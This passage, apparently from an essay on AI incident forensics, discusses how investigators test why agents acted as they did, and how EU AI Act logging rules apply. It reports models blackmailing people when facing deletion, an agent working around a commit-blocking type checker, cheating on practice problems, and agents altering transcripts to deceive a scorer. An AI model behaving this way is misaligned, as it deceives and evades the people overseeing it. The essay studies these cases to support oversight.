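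Anthropic has also tested NLA descriptions by intervention. In a rhyming couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and editing the activations to match, made the model end the line with "mouse" about half the time, so the activations clearly influenced its choice. According to Šekrst and Geld, such tests don't establish that a state is a belief. If an NLA description indicates that a model believes it is in a test, the state might represent only that the prompt looks artificial, and such a state would respond to the same interventions. This difference matters to an investigator because a model might notice that a prompt looks artificial and draw no conclusion from it.

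Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how a network works, and towards safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing need to find the causes of real incidents. Another is that newer models put less of their thinking into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This fits the CHIVE result, since a tool can be accurate enough to raise suspicions for somebody to check without being accurate enough to explain an incident.

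### Training models on the results

CHIVE's experiments also provide training data. The researchers showed a model its own transcript with a possible edit, asked whether the edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the answers found by experiment. Both models they trained, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, became substantially better at predicting the effects of edits. They also improved on questions with a planted hint, which their training data had not targeted. Earlier work by Guo and colleagues had trained and tested each model on one kind of task.

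The trained models came close to Opus 4.8 but did not clearly beat it, even though Opus 4.8 was given the same transcripts without special training. There was also no sign that the trained models had information about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. So the training teaches a model to predict how a particular model tends to behave, which is useful, but it doesn't give the model access to its own reasons.

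Predicting the effect of a given edit is also easier than finding the cause, because somebody has already suggested one. The researchers trained models to write open-ended explanations, the kind Crane would have needed. On new cases, these explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific edits that often did not have the claimed effect.

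### The obvious motive for blackmail

After a serious incident, people want to know whether the model made a mistake or knowingly acted against their wishes. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this investigation model forensics. It gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. A simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval may be enough if the model was confused and was only trying to make the system faster, but a model that meant to escape oversight will look for a way around the filter.

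An obvious motive for a model's action can go untested. In one set of experiments, models facing deletion blackmailed people, and self-preservation seemed to explain it. The prompt also told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate.

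The 86% figure alone would badly overstate how readily the model blackmails people without prompting. But the drop to 18% doesn't show that the model is safe, because that is still a very high rate for blackmail, and the instruction may have worked by leading the model to think about its own survival. The experiment establishes that one sentence made a large difference, but not how the model processed it.

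Removing one factor at a time can also hide a cause. Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar, and in 65% of runs the model disclosed concerns in the email. Removing the ethical content from the files lowered this to 35%, and removing several other factors as well lowered it to about 3%. Changing the country to Sweden made a difference only after the researchers had removed several stronger factors.

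The recipient also affected how often the model disclosed its concerns. It told the company's board in 88% of runs, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. If it had acted purely on ethical grounds, it should have told the regulator much more often. The model gave many motives in its stated reasons, and ethics was not the most cited, although it had the largest measured effect.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

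In a more ordinary case from the same line of work, a developer asks Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to add a type checker to a software library and then commit the change (save it to the project's history). The checker looks for code that handles the wrong kind of data, and it blocks any commit while errors remain. The library already contains a great many errors. The model can fix them all, or it can violate its instructions by working around the checker. It chose a workaround in 13% of runs, often after writing that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

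That remark suggests laziness, but it could be a rationalisation. The investigators therefore worked out what each explanation predicted and changed the task to test it:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it takes fewer workarounds | The rate fell smoothly |
| The model mistakenly thinks it should leave the errors alone | When asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
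| The model knows the developer would object | After a workaround, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss it | It never did |

The first result would be weak evidence by itself, because a model that thought a huge clean-up was outside its task would also use fewer workarounds as the number of errors fell. The second result makes that explanation less likely, though a model's advice about someone else's work may differ from what it does when its own commit fails.

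The third explanation is the hardest to rule out. A model could know that the developer would object to the workaround and still not try to hide it. It might also have recognised the choice of review as a test, or not understood what the choice was for. In *Model Incrimination*, the investigators list such possibilities and conclude that the laziness is real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment, but that they "could easily be wrong". They rely on agreement between independent experiments because there is no record of the model's true motive to check the results against. Anthropic follows a similar practice in its own tests, treating a model's written reasoning with caution and comparing it with what happens in similar runs.

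A fix that works may not identify the cause either. In another task, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by copying the answers to the practice problems into its solution. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The investigators concluded that it had shown poor judgement. I think that conclusion is plausible but unproved, because a model that knew it was cheating might also stop once it had to report on itself.

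### From a changed rate to a single event

All of these experiments measure rates, whereas Crane wanted to know what caused one deletion. The blackmail figures show how far a rate can take an investigator. Imagine 100 runs, each with its own fixed sequence of random draws. With the instruction, 86 end in blackmail. Without it, 18 do. At most 18 of the 86 would therefore have ended in blackmail anyway, so at least 68 of them, or 79%, depended on the instruction. Only 14 runs ended without blackmail when the instruction was present, so at least four of the 18 must be among the 86, and at most 82 of those, or 95%, depended on it. In general, if $p_1$ is the rate with the suspected cause and $p_0$ the rate without it:

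$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} \;\le\; P(\text{this event needed the cause}) \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

For a single case of blackmail, the instruction was probably necessary. For a single Kimi K2.5 email, the fall from 65% to 35% implies a probability between 46% and 100% that the ethical content was necessary, which is too wide a range to be confident that it was. More runs would make the two rates more precise but would not narrow this range.

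An event can also need several causes. The PocketOS deletion may have needed both the broken credential and the stray token. Investigators don't have to estimate a probability for the token, because Railway's software would have refused the deletion request without a valid one. They can often establish this kind of cause for a single event because ordinary software follows fixed rules, but they can usually give only a probability for causes that acted by influencing the model.

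If the behaviour is rare, investigators can start the reruns partway through the session, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests for long tasks. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in one of 1,000 reruns from the beginning, in ten of 1,000 from when it encounters the broken credential, and in 600 of 1,000 from just after it reads the token. Deletion became likely only once the agent had read the token, so investigators can test edits at that point with a few dozen runs each.

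### What a replay needs

None of this is possible unless somebody kept the right records before the incident. A faithful replay needs:

- The full message history, exactly as the model received it, with its standing instructions and the results of every tool call. If compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction, a copy of the chat as she saw it would not reproduce the model's input.
- Snapshots of the files the agent could read. Without the file that held the token, a copy of the PocketOS agent could not find it.
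- The same model version with the same settings, since a newer model may behave differently.
- The state of outside services, such as which volumes existed at Railway and what its software returned.

The last item is often the hardest. Another language model can imitate a service's replies, but then the result depends on how good the imitation is. AISI (2026) and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) both investigate why Mythos 5 acted as it did in July. An exact replay of its worst run would need the same maintainer and the same objections, and it would be irresponsible to expose those people to the agent again.

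METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its break-in at Hugging Face, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. They could therefore form hypotheses from the transcripts but not test them on that model.

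Some of those transcripts were also false. The agents believed that a scorer would read the transcripts and had researched how to edit or delete them. METR found successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A log is good evidence only if the agent cannot write to it. The framework, or preferably the outside service, should record each request as it arrives.

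A log is also of little use if nobody looks at it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and announced three in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as serious.

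A complete and trustworthy log proves what request the agent sent, when, and with which access token, as well as what the model wrote beforehand. It does not prove that the model's words caused the action. Without a replay, the investigator can only compare plausible explanations.

### Articles 12 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats recording events and explaining decisions as separate duties. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Other articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months in most cases. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system significantly affects them. The company using the system must explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and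 the main elements of the decision.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12, to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same definition of high risk. When these articles start to apply to a company depends on the final form of that proposal and on what the company's system does. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS would not normally count as high-risk.

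To comply with Article 12, a bank that uses an agent to assess loan applications could have the agent's framework record each input, tool call, policy check and result, with the time and the model version. The article doesn't require file snapshots or a model that investigators can run again, so the bank could comply and still be unable to replay a disputed decision.

Article 86 does not require a description of the model's internal workings either. The bank could state what the agent contributed, who made the final decision and which facts counted most. To find those facts, it should run counterfactual tests instead of asking the agent. If raising the applicant's income by €300 a month changes a refusal to an approval in 28 of 30 reruns, the bank can tell the applicant that the extra income would probably have changed the result. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar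 right under data protection law, after a company refused someone a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that handing over a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, and suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Even a result that holds in 28 of 30 reruns gives only a probable reason for a single refusal. If the bank instead uses ordinary software to refuse every applicant below a fixed income, whatever the agent recommends, the bank can tell each of those applicants exactly why they were refused.
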